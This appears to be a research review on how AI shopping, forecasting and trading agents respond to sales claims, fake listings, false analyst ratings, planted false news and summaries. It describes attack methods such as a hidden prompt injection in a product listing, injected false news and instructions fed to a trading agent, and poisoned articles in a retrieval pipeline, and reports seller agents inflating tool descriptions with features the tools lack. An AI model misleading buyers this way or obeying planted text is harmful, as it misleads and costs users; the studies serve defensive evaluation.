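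The study used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The two products in each pair had the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications. At every price, a model judged each pair 24 times. The claim appeared equally often on each product and in the left and right positions. The main audit had 113,472 trials and covered seven models, with the full set of claims tested on GPT-4o.

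At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones described as "our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. It also chose headphones with a note about a printed serial number 99% of the time, although a serial number gives shoppers little reason to buy. When the price rose, GPT-4o stopped choosing the headphones with the serial number note at a premium of 2%, but kept choosing the best-seller until the premium reached 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair.

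Six of the conditions tested on headphones won at least 95% of the trials at equal prices. Their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6%, for "only a few left in stock", to 21.4%, for a claim to be the number one best-seller with over 100,000 customers.

Ranking claims by how often GPT-4o chooses the product can put them in the wrong order. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the nearly sold-out headphones 95% of the time, but it would apparently pay almost nothing extra for them. When one pair was described as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers and the other as returned by 1 out of 10, GPT-4o chose the first only 72% of the time. Yet this wording was worth 22.3% of the price, about 14 times as much as the scarcity claim.

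Weaker claims of popularity had little effect on GPT-4o. The effect was 0.7% for "a popular choice" and 1.3% for "chosen by over 1,000 customers". It was much larger for a best-seller claim that cited 10,000 customers. Because the wording changed along with the number, it's unclear whether the extra customers or the word "best-selling" made the difference.

GPT-4o responded much more strongly to endorsements that were relevant to the product. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, where "recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%. However, the model had no way to check whether any experts had made these recommendations.

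The other models responded differently. The table gives price-equivalents for headphones. Its last column shows how often a model picked the more expensive of two otherwise identical products when their prices differed by 10% and neither carried a claim.

| Model | Best-seller, 10,000 customers | Number one, 100,000 customers | Audio experts | Few left in stock | Kept, not returned | Picked the pricier twin |
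|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% or less | 7.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | over 110% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | over 110% | 44% |
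| Jev | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

Buecheler and colleagues separately tested Jev, a newer kind of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. They left Llama-3.1-8B, the seventh model in the main audit, out of the comparison because it picked the first option about 97% of the time.

The last column is needed because a price-equivalent depends on both how attractive the claim is and how much price affects the model's choices. Nova Micro looks very easy to persuade, but price barely affects what it chooses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, chose the headphones with the expert claim 75% of the time at equal prices, but even a small price difference outweighed the claim. It avoided the headphones that were nearly sold out, choosing them in only 19% of trials.

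The percentages are approximate. For GPT-4o and the 10,000-customer claim, results for individual pairs of headphones ranged from 10% to more than 26%. Rewording the shopping request changed the results for some of the strongest claims by up to eight percentage points, though the four social-proof claims stayed in the same order.

These numbers also can't be compared directly with those from the mock shop to show that a tenth of a star beats any sales claim, because small differences count for much more when the products are otherwise identical. GPT-4o almost never picked the pricier of two identical headphones, even when the prices differed by only 2%. Among the varied products of the mock shop, a 10% price rise cut a product's odds by only 14% to 19%. The same is true of ratings. The formula for Claude Sonnet 4 implies that it would pick the better-rated of eight identical products 19%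 of the time, but it did so 71% of the time. A price-equivalent is useful for ranking claims within one experiment, but sellers can't use it to work out how much more to charge on Amazon.

### A deal too good to be true

The ratings and claims in these two studies were all believable, but Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, published one practitioner's test of a listing that should have raised suspicion. On 14 and 15 November 2026, the practitioner had nine models shop for six Christmas presents, including slippers, a scented candle and an air fryer. For each present, the models could search ten invented listings, ask the user a question, or buy.

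Most listings differed from the others in one way, such as a higher rating, a lower price or a refund offer. The fake deal had a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and cost a fifth to a quarter of the usual price. The fake candle, for example, had 39,000 reviews and cost $6, alongside candles priced at $24 to $40.

A 5.0 average from that many reviews is very unlikely to be honest. Even if the site rounds its ratings, at least 95% of the reviewers must have given five stars. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a study that simulates buyers and sellers, a sample of 18,443 real Amazon reviews of 120 products averaged 4.20 stars, and only 68.7% gave five stars.

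The models bought the fake deal on 37% of the trips on which it was available:

| Model | Bought the fake deal |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% |
| Claude Haiku | 60% |

Each company's top model did best. Claude Opus never bought the fake, though the practitioner could only guess why. It may still fall for other kinds of fakes. Claude Opus 4.7 often recommended Luo and Chen's invented brands, whose pages contained nothing as odd as a $6 candle with 39,000 perfect reviews.

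Models wrote that a deal looked suspicious 315 times, but in 137 of those cases they bought the fake anyway. In one case, Claude Sonnet suspected that an air fryer's price was a trap, but leaned towards buying it after finding nothing else in the data to support the suspicion. Across the 315 cases, the models asked the user a question ten times, always about slipper sizes. Some models don't show their reasoning, so the count of 315 may be too low.

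Models bought the fake on 19% of trips when the user had no preference, 40% when the user wanted the very best and 53% when the user wanted the best value. In the mock shop, models gave ratings less weight when the user was interested in low prices. Here the fake was also the cheapest product, so that interest made models more likely to buy it. They also bought it 65% of the time when it was first in the list, compared with 34% when it was elsewhere.

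Another listing on every shelf contained a prompt injection, a hidden note telling AI systems to choose it. The models chose this listing on only 14 of 6,156 trips, all of them Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's. They chose the fake deal, which contained no instructions, on 1,202 of 3,239 trips. A cleverer note might have worked more often, but these models were far more likely to be misled by false facts than to follow hidden instructions.

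The fake deal combined a perfect rating, a huge number of reviews and a very low price, so the results don't show how much each contributed. When the practitioner removed the fake deal, the listing with 4.9 stars won 78% of purchases and the one with a genuinely lower price won only 16%, which suggests that the rating accounted for much of the fake deal's appeal. The practitioner also tested the models directly, so the results may not apply to the companies' shopping apps, which may have extra checks.

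### Isn't it sensible to trust ratings?

A shopper who knows nothing else about two products should usually pick the one with more stars. Alma Economics estimates that the great majority of reviews are honest, so ratings still carry information. Sales claims can carry information too, and Buecheler and colleagues stipulated that every claim they gave the models was true of its product. Popularity and expert approval are reasonable grounds for paying a bit more, so a high price-equivalent doesn't prove that a model is irrational.

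A small difference in average rating deserves more weight when the products have more reviews. In the Amazon sample, individual ratings typically fell about 1.4 stars from the mean. An average of 100 such ratings would be off by about 0.14 star through chance, and an average of 10,000 by about 0.014. A lead of 0.1 star is therefore much stronger evidence of a real difference with 10,000 reviews than with 100. Allouah and colleagues used a formula that gives the lead the same weight in both cases, so their estimates can't show whether models give it more weight when there are more reviews.

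Some of the models' behaviour would be hard to justify even if every seller were honest. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" describe the same product, but GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for the first. Llama-3.3-70B and Jev would pay nothing extra. There is also no good reason to prefer the top row of a page that lists products in random order.

Allouah and colleagues in a sense tested false ratings, because no customer had ever given the altered ones. The models had no way of knowing this, so the estimates describe an undetectable fake, which earns the seller as much as an equally high honest rating. The Christmas test instead measured whether models act on visible warning signs, and most of them often didn't.

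Neither design shows how often such fakes stay up on real marketplaces, which remove some of them. The designs also can't measure the harm to the buyer, because an invented candle has no true quality to compare with that of the one next to it.

### Sellers that inflate their own descriptions

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm in a market where AI agents both wrote and read the descriptions. The goods were data tools, programs that collect information from Amazon or Instagram, rather than consumer products. Ten real tools competed on each platform to answer 360 questions, such as the price or bestseller rank of a particular product. The researchers ran every tool on every question beforehand, so they knew which questions each tool could answer.

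Each tool had a seller agent, which saw a real sample of the tool's output, all the competitors' descriptions and the latest sales. Its only instruction was to get the tool selected more often, with no mention of exaggeration or honesty. The sellers could rewrite their tools' descriptions in each of 19 rounds. For each question, the buyer agents, Claude Code and Codex, chose a tool based only on the descriptions.

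Tang and colleagues used five models as sellers. With each one, the tools' descriptions came to promise more, including information that the tools mostly failed to return, an effect the researchers called toolflation. On Amazon, the original descriptions each contained an average of 0.4 promises of such information. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

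The milder exaggeration did buyers little harm. Their success rate never fell by more than seven percentage points from start to finish, and it rose in 11 of 16 markets, probably because the longer lists of features helped them tell good tools apart. Honest competition still suffered in some of these markets. The best Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 47% when Grok 4.6 wrote the descriptions, and to 21% when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did. Other capable tools gained most of the share it lost.

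With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools sounded alike, and buyers then chose the first tool in the list 61% to 79% of the time. On Amazon, the share of buyers' questions that got answered fell from nearly 90% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking tools at random. Buyers chose tools that could answer almost nothing between a quarter and two fifths of the time.

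Economists have long predicted something like this for claims that sellers can make freely and buyers can't check. If every seller makes the same claim, buyers learn nothing from it, and good products earn no more than bad ones. The experiment made that outcome more likely by hiding prices, vendor names and past sales from the buyers and giving them no memory of tools that had performed poorly. A real marketplace could show its own records of what each tool returns, or use reputation penalties like those *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tests on merchant agents.

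A seller agent can also increase sales without exaggerating. When Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite a product's title using only its real features, the product's market share rose by three to six percentage points on average, depending on the shopping model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 24 points.

Tang and colleagues found that adding one sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools return reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's exaggeration to a mild level. Telling the sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected made the exaggeration worse. Vendors write these instructions and may prefer the one about revenue.

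## Experiments with false news and altered ratings on investment questions

Judging a language model's investment advice is harder than checking whether a phone it recommends exists, because nobody knows at the time what the share price will do. Most researchers have therefore measured whether a model changes its answer after reading a slanted opinion or a false report. A few have also calculated what the changed answers would have earned or lost.

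### Analyst ratings, real and false

Stock analysts write reports on companies and sum up their view in a rating, which is bullish if they expect the share to do well and bearish if they expect it to do badly. Analysts tend to be too optimistic, partly from overconfidence and partly because their employers may want business from the companies they rate. A model that reads such a report gets both facts and a slanted opinion.

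Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, tested how readily models adopt an analyst's opinion. They collected 8,868 analyst reports from Yahoo Finance, of which 72% were bullish and only 26 reports were bearish. A typical report is about 4,000 tokens long and gives its rating in the first sentence, so they could change the rating without changing anything else. Each model read every report in three versions: the original, one without the first sentence, and one with a different rating chosen at random. The prompt asked the model to analyse the report logically and give its own rating of bullish, neutral or bearish.

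They measured agreement with a herding score:

herding score = (1/N) × Σ I(mᵢ, aᵢ)

Here N is the number of reports, mᵢ is the model's rating of report i, and aᵢ is the rating it is compared with, either the analyst's or the false one. I equals 1 when the two ratings match and 0 when they don't. The score is the share of reports on which the model's rating matches the comparison rating.

The paper counts 18 models, although its results cover 19. This table shows eight of them:

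| Model | Agreed with analyst, rating removed | Agreed with analyst, rating shown | Agreed with false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91.0% | 97.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 98.3% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 57.3% | 78.0% | 55.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |
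| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |

Showing GPT-5 the analyst's rating raised its agreement with the analyst from 87.4% to 94.6%, removing more than half of their disagreements. The high agreement without the rating is unsurprising, because the rest of the report still supports the analyst's view and a model that always answered "bullish" would agree with 72% of the ratings. GPT-5's results for the separate sectors imply slightly lower averages, about 85% without the rating and 93% with it.

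The false ratings are a harder test because the report no longer supports the rating. Agreement with the false ratings ranged from 11.5% to 60.4% across the 19 models and averaged 38%, although the paper's text gives the average as about 30%.

The models would have agreed with some of the false ratings even without seeing them. With the rating removed, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on about 13% of reports, so its own judgement could have matched a false rating on at most that share. The false rating must therefore have changed its answer on at least about a fifth of the reports. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives almost two fifths. Gemma-7B followed the real ratings but apparently not the false ones, so it's possible for a small, old model to notice that a rating doesn't fit the text.

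Most of the false ratings were downgrades, since a bullish report could only become neutral or bearish. People who promote stocks usually want upgrades, and the averages don't show whether models accept false upgrades as easily. The forgery was also crude. Rewriting the whole report to fit the new rating would probably work better, just as Luo and Chen's wholly invented product pages worked better than pages with a swapped brand name.

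### Were the analysts worth copying?

Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with how the shares later performed. For each report, they calculated how far the share's return over the 60 trading days after publication was above or below what the market's movement would predict. They labelled the top 30% of each year's reports bullish, the bottom 30% bearish and the middle 40% neutral.

The analysts' ratings matched these labels 33.1% of the time. GPT-5's ratings matched 33.0% of the time when it saw the analyst's rating and 33.6% when it didn't. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 40%, and picking among the three ratings at random would have scored about 33%.

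By this measure, neither the analysts nor the models showed any useful skill. GPT-5 lost almost nothing by following the analysts, because its own judgement was no better. The herding can still do harm, because a chatbot asked for a second opinion on an analyst's report will often repeat the analyst's view, and the person asking may take the agreement as confirmation.

Several small models scored about six percentage points lower without the rating, which Hu and Zhao interpret as a sign that models depend on human opinion. Gemma-7B, for example, fell from 32.9% to 26.7%. But a model that guessed without reading the reports would score between 30% and 40%, whatever mix of answers it gave. Something else must therefore explain a score below 30%, perhaps answers in an unusable format.

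Forecasts of company earnings show a similar pattern. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 fairly small models forecast the next quarter's earnings per share from companies' quarterly filings. In one version, the models gave a forecast directly, and in the other they gave an adjustment to the analysts' average. The second method raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5% but made the forecasts less accurate. The format itself pulls answers towards the analysts' average, so the result isn't a pure measure of how much the models defer to analysts. It does show that forecasts can look more professional while being less accurate.

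### False reports and a trading agent

A false report of an event can do more damage than an analyst's rating, which is only an opinion. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recall that hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013 and posted a false report of an attack on the White House. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value.

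Wang and Saxena studied how a trading agent, a language model that reads market data and news and places orders, responds to false news. Some brokers now let customers use such agents. Robinhood, for example, began a trial in 2026 that lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts.

The agent in the study made each decision with a single call to GPT-4o-mini. It received recent prices, indicators calculated from them, its current holdings, the money available and a selection of news. Its instructions were to follow price trends and hold one position at a time. It answered "buy", "sell" or "hold", along with a number of shares.

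The study covered 15 US stocks, including Apple, Amazon and ExxonMobil, and about 10,000 decisions. In the main comparison, Wang and Saxena added false information to the agent's news 3,750 times and injected instructions 3,000 times. They counted a success whenever the action or the number of shares differed from the agent's decision without the added text, even if the change wasn't one an attacker would want.

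As a control, they also gave the agent the same decisions 150 times with nothing added, and it never changed its answer. Random variation therefore can't explain the results.

False information changed 62% of decisions, and injected instructions changed 14%:

| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| Fake panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 61.6% |
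| A few selected indicators | 52.5% |
| General claims about investor mood | 50.7% |
| All injected instructions | 13.8% |

False news probably works better than an order to abandon its rules because the agent's job is to act on news, and the order conflicts with that job. In the Christmas shopping test, models similarly bought the suspiciously cheap fake far more often than they obeyed a hidden note.

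The two groups overlap somewhat. The texts with selected indicators also included an instruction to rely on those indicators alone. Leaving them out would raise the rate for false information slightly, to 64%. Some of the injected instructions were designed to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have, and leaving those out raises the rate for instructions to 16%. The gap between the two rates remains large either way.

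Two of the false reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run, but removing a sign of credibility could make such a report fail completely.

A second experiment used 22 false items modelled on the kinds of events that move share prices. The agent changed 543 of 990 decisions, or 55%. False news about regulators and legal matters had the largest effect, changing 67% of decisions, followed by news about a company's management, insiders and short sellers (64%). General talk about a stock's prospects changed only 26%. When the agent changed its decision, it moved in the intended direction 87% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, false bad news led the agent to cancel a purchase, which might also suit a forger.

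The control with nothing added cannot rule out that any extra paragraph, true or false, might change the agent's decisions. Wang and Saxena partly addressed this in another test, where they showed the agent false news about a company other than the one it was trading. It changed only 7% of its decisions. The agent did check which company a report was about, but it had no way to verify the report.

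### What the agent was about to do

False information changed 87% of decisions about Amazon and 34% of those about Microsoft. This gap was wider than the gap between the different kinds of false information.

Part of the difference comes from what the agent would have done without the false information. It was about to leave ten of the stocks alone and buy the other five. On average, false information changed 68% of decisions in the first group and 48% in the second, but the kind of information mattered a great deal:

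| Added text | Agent about to do nothing | Agent about to buy |
|---|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 69% | 100% |
| Fake panel of technical indicators | 91% | 12% |

Wang and Saxena argue that a fake panel can create a reason to trade but can't overturn a purchase that the agent's real indicators support. But they describe the panels as written to suggest that the price will rise, so a simpler explanation may be that an agent already about to buy has no reason to change its decision after reading more good news. The test counts this as a failed attack, so the 12% may be weak evidence of the agent's resistance. The test would also count an attack as failed if a false item made the agent surer of a bad purchase.

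The same problem affects the agents that already owned the stock. In a smaller test, none of them changed their decisions, but only because they were going to sell anyway.

False good news also changed more decisions than false bad news in every matched pair. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while one of weak earnings changed 22%. An agent with no shares can buy on good news but often does nothing in response to bad news. One might expect the opposite from the 2013 crash, when most of the people and programs reacting already had something to sell.

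Each stock was in only one group on the day of the test, so the difference in rates between the groups may be due to other traits of the stocks about to be bought, such as their industry or how much the model knew about the companies. Microsoft had the lowest rate of any stock, even though it was in the group that usually had the higher rate.

### Newer models and the warning label

GPT-4o-mini was already a cheap model in 2024, when it was released. Wang and Saxena chose it because news loses its trading value quickly and ordinary investors won't pay much for each decision. Their cost argument is fair, but cheap models have improved a great deal since then, so the 62% isn't a reliable estimate for today's agents.

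Parts of the experiment were repeated with other models. Each configuration paired one of five strong false items with one of five stocks and was run three times. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of configurations, compared with 44% for GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-5 was better in some respects. It ignored the false reports of specific events for the two stocks it didn't hold, but for the three it held, it changed its decision in 33% to 100% of runs. It did worse than GPT-4o on the fake indicator panel, which changed 60% of its decisions and none of GPT-4o's. With only five stocks, these results could easily differ in a larger test.

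GPT-5's answers also vary from run to run, so Wang and Saxena used the most common of three answers as its normal decision. Some of the 45% may still be ordinary variation, since the control of 150 unchanged decisions was for GPT-4o-mini.

In all of these tests, the false item came at the end of the news under a label marking it as adversarial. Real false news doesn't come with a warning. Wang and Saxena therefore took 12 of their strongest items, removed the label and put each item at the top of the news as an ordinary headline. They tried this on four models and three stocks:

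| Model | Decisions changed, item flagged | Decisions changed, item blended in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Testing models with flagged false news can understate the risk, because a model may pass by distrusting anything with a warning label, without being any better at recognising false news. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked immune on the flagged test, but it recommended Luo and Chen's invented products, whose pages had no warning label, in about half of its answers.

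Wang and Saxena changed both the item's position and its label, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Moving a headline from the bottom to the top could have a large effect by itself, as it did with polluted search results. The 46% figure also comes from items that had already worked well on GPT-4o-mini, so the average false headline would presumably have less effect.

### False articles among real ones

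A real investor's agent might see a false report alongside several true ones that contradict it. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines to the agent's news, and one false report still changed the decision every time. But the extra headlines were general market commentary, repeated from a set of twelve, and none contradicted the false report. The study therefore doesn't show how the agent would decide if, for example, Reuters reported on the same morning that the company had denied the story.

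Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, made false articles compete with real journalism. They built three forecasting systems on small open models. Each system took a question, searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles, kept the most relevant ones, summarised them and estimated a probability. The 500 questions, only some of which concerned money, came from prediction sites such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events, and all had known answers.

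In one of the systems, a single false article moved 56% of the forecasts that began below 50% to above 50%. Five articles moved 74% and ten moved 89%. One question was whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, which it did not. Five false articles raised the forecast from 15% to 95%, while the betting market put the chance at 9%.

Lu and Zhang also ran a comparison that the trading study lacks. When they added five balanced articles on the same topic, 30% of the same forecasts still rose above 50%. Just rerunning the system moved 12% of forecasts across the 50% mark. So much of the 74% comes from reading more articles, and the false content accounts for about 44 percentage points.

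The search returned the false articles for 84% of the question-and-article pairs. The models rated their relevance at 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for real articles, because the false ones had been written to address the question. Their position in the search results mattered here too. Forecasts moved by an average of 26 percentage points when a false article came first, but by only 8 when the highest-ranked one was seventh or lower. The publisher's name made no difference.

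The systems were weak forecasters even without false articles. Each forecast was scored by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The best system averaged 0.184 before any false articles were added. Always answering 15%, the share of questions that turned out "yes", would have scored 0.127, and the betting markets scored 0.074. Five false articles per question raised the best system's score to 0.372, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A stronger model might give a single article less weight, but Lu and Zhang tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters.

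### Changed trades and changed profits

False news can change an investment decision without reducing the investor's returns. To measure its financial effect, Wang and Saxena ran their agent day by day over two months of real prices for six stocks. The agent started with $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000.

A single false item had little effect. On average, the account ended $30 higher after false good news and $125 higher after false bad news. Ordinary market movements can easily obscure the effect of one forced trade.

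Repeated false news did much more, because it kept the agent on one side of the market. Each false piece of good news led it to put about $16,000 into the stock, roughly 80% of what it could spend. Its profit then depended on what the stock happened to do:

| Stock | Repeated false good news | Repeated false bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Google | +$668 | −$783 |
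| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

The figures are differences from the same agent without false news. The misled agent made more money on five of the six stocks after false good news. Most of these stocks were rising, so the agent profited by luck when the false news pushed it to buy. Without Micron, the average gain drops from $1,309 to $590. The agent also took more risk. Its largest fall from a previous peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average, and the same trades would have lost money in a falling market.

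In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link between changed decisions and profits. They had an agent trade Bitcoin over 60 days in 2023 and fed it news with subtle alterations, such as a changed figure or a shift in tone. With only the news altered, the agent made a different decision on 14 of the 60 days (23.3%). When they also altered the agent's prompt to encourage habits such as overconfidence, it made a different decision on 16 days (26.7%).

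The agent's return over the period fell only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other methods of producing misleading news changed fewer decisions but raised the return to between 40% and 53%. The number of changed decisions is a more reliable measure than the return, because with only one asset and 60 days, a couple of lucky trades can outweigh all the others.

Tests on past prices have further problems. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance. Only 26.8% mentioned look-ahead bias, in which a model benefits from information that wasn't available at the time. If a model was trained in 2024, for instance, its training data may include how Bitcoin did in 2023. Only 1.2% mentioned survivorship bias, which comes from leaving out companies that failed. Kong and colleagues also warn that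 simulated profits often leave out trading costs.

Wang and Saxena guarded against the first problem by giving their agent only information from before each day's close and executing its orders at the next opening price. Comparing the same agent with and without false news also cancels out some errors that affect both runs. But they chose large, well-known companies, and a small company's shares can react far more sharply to a false report.

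They also assumed that the agent's own orders didn't affect the price. That is reasonable for one account with $20,000, but their greatest worry is that thousands of agents might read the same false headline and trade in the same direction within seconds. None of these experiments tested that. Multiplying $16,000 by the number of agents gives the total size of the orders, but not their effect on the price or who would profit.

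### When contrary evidence fails to change the answer

*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have built-in investment preferences and whether contrary evidence can shift them. It found almost the opposite of the earlier experiments, in which models looked too easy to sway.

They chose 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for the previous five years, so that the models would know them. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote invented arguments for buying and selling each stock. Every argument for buying predicted a 5% rise, and every argument for selling predicted a 5% fall. Lee and colleagues gave six models equal numbers of both and asked for a decision ten times per stock, shuffling the arguments each time. They then calculated a preference score:

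preference score = |number of buys − number of sells| / 10

A score of 1 means that the model made the same choice all ten times. Choosing by coin flip would give an average score of about 0.25. Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96 in every sector, so it nearly always favoured one answer even though the arguments were balanced. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48, not far above the coin-flip average.

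Four of the six models had clearly stronger preferences about some company sizes than others, and three of those four, led by DeepSeek-V3, were most consistent about the largest companies. Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies, which goes a little beyond what the score can show, because the score doesn't distinguish buying from selling. The models may just have firmer views about companies they have read more about.

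Lee and colleagues then took the sectors and company sizes where each model's preferences were strongest and gave the model more evidence against its preference than for it. When all the evidence opposed the preference, every model switched almost every time. When they included even a little evidence for the preference, the models switched much less often, although most of the evidence still opposed it. The models with the strongest preferences were the least likely to switch.

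Sticking with a view when three arguments oppose it and two support it can be reasonable, since a human analyst wouldn't just count the arguments either. In another test, Lee and colleagues used the finding that most of the models preferred the argument that a falling stock would recover to the argument that a rising one would keep rising. They made the opposing argument predict a price change of 15%, while the preferred argument predicted only 5%. Most models still switched less than 60% of the time, which is harder to justify.

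The models in this study are from 2025 or earlier, and Lee and colleagues say their design doesn't suit reasoning models, which could add up the percentages. They also selected only companies that had stayed in the index, a practice Kong and colleagues criticise, though it matters less here because the study didn't measure profits. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) goes further by testing whether a change inside the model can strengthen or weaken such a preference.

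Language models can accept a false headline and yet resist a majority of the evidence. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already found both tendencies in general question answering. Models readily accepted outside information that contradicted what they had learned in training, as long as it was coherent and convincing. But when some of the information agreed with what they had learned, they tended to favour that part and discount the rest.

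The effect of new information therefore depends on whether the model has anything to weigh against it. Wang and Saxena's false reports described sudden events that the model couldn't have learned about in training, and none of the other headlines contradicted them. Lee and colleagues' models were in a similar position when they saw only contrary evidence, and they switched almost every time. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' Bitcoin agent changed its decision on 18.3% of days when it also received a summary of past price movements, down from 26.7% without the summary.

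This suggests that accurate coverage may not always correct a false report. Suppose a model that already leans towards buying a well-known company reads one false article praising the company and three true ones describing its troubles. The model may give the false article more weight than the other three because it matches the model's preference. If the model leaned towards selling instead, the three true articles would probably outweigh the false one. None of these studies tested a false report, true reports and a built-in preference about the same company together, although an investor's assistant is likely to face that combination.

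## Experiments on summaries that change the decision

In the investment experiments, researchers planted false news or changed an analyst's rating. A true summary of an honest source can also lead the reader to a different decision than the full text would.

A summary can leave out a whole topic, such as a company's debt, or it can drop a caveat. If a company's sales rose 12% mostly because of one large order that won't recur, a summary that gives only the 12% omits what the reader needs to interpret it. Tone matters too. If the company's debt doubled, "sales rose 12%, though debt is worth watching" makes that sound minor. Order can also have an effect, because a reader who sees the good news first may form an opinion before reaching the bad.

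Some researchers have measured these effects on language models that read summaries, and others on people. The two kinds of study need separate treatment because a change in a model's verdict on a company filing is poor evidence of what a shopper would do.

### Models that read twenty bullets instead of a filing

For *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 300 quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present their results to analysts. All came from the large American companies in the S&P 100 and covered three quarters of fiscal 2025. From each filing, the researchers took the section in which management explains the results.

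A language model compressed each document into 20 bullets, about 4% to 5% of its original length. A decision model then read either the original or the bullets and estimated the probabilities that the share's return over the next quarter would be below −5% (bearish), above 5% (bullish) or in between (neutral). The decision models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each read every text three times, and the label with the highest average probability was taken as its decision.

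The decision flip rate is the share of documents for which a model reaches a different verdict from the summary than from the full text:

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ I(verdict from summary i ≠ verdict from original i)

N is the number of documents, and I equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they match. Models sometimes give different answers to the same text, so Lee and colleagues also had them reread the originals and counted how often their verdicts changed.

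| What the decision model read | Filings: verdicts flipped | Filings: average distance | Calls: verdicts flipped | Calls: average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
| The 20 bullets | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the bullets in the table. Summaries by the other three models tested also flipped verdicts more than twice as often as rereading did. The result doesn't depend much on the decision model either, since the flip rate for filings was 33.0% with Gemini and 29.9% with Claude. On a subset of 150 documents, the flip rate was still well above the rate for rereading when summaries could have up to 40 bullets.

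### How far the probabilities moved

The flip rate misses any loss of confidence that leaves the verdict unchanged. The distance in the table, known as total variation distance, includes these smaller shifts:

distance = ½ × (|change in bearish| + |change in neutral| + |change in bullish|)

The vertical bars mean that rises and falls both count as positive. When one label gains probability, the others lose the same amount overall, so the sum counts every shift twice and the formula halves it. The distance runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all.

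Suppose a model reads a full filing and gives probabilities of 0.1 for bearish, 0.3 for neutral and 0.6 for bullish. After reading the summary, it gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, and the verdict changes from bullish to bearish. If the probabilities had moved only to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the distance would be 0.1 and the verdict would still be bullish. But the verdict can also change when the distance is small. If the probabilities go from 0.10, 0.44 and 0.46 to 0.10, 0.46 and 0.44, the distance is 0.02 and the verdict changes from bullish to neutral.

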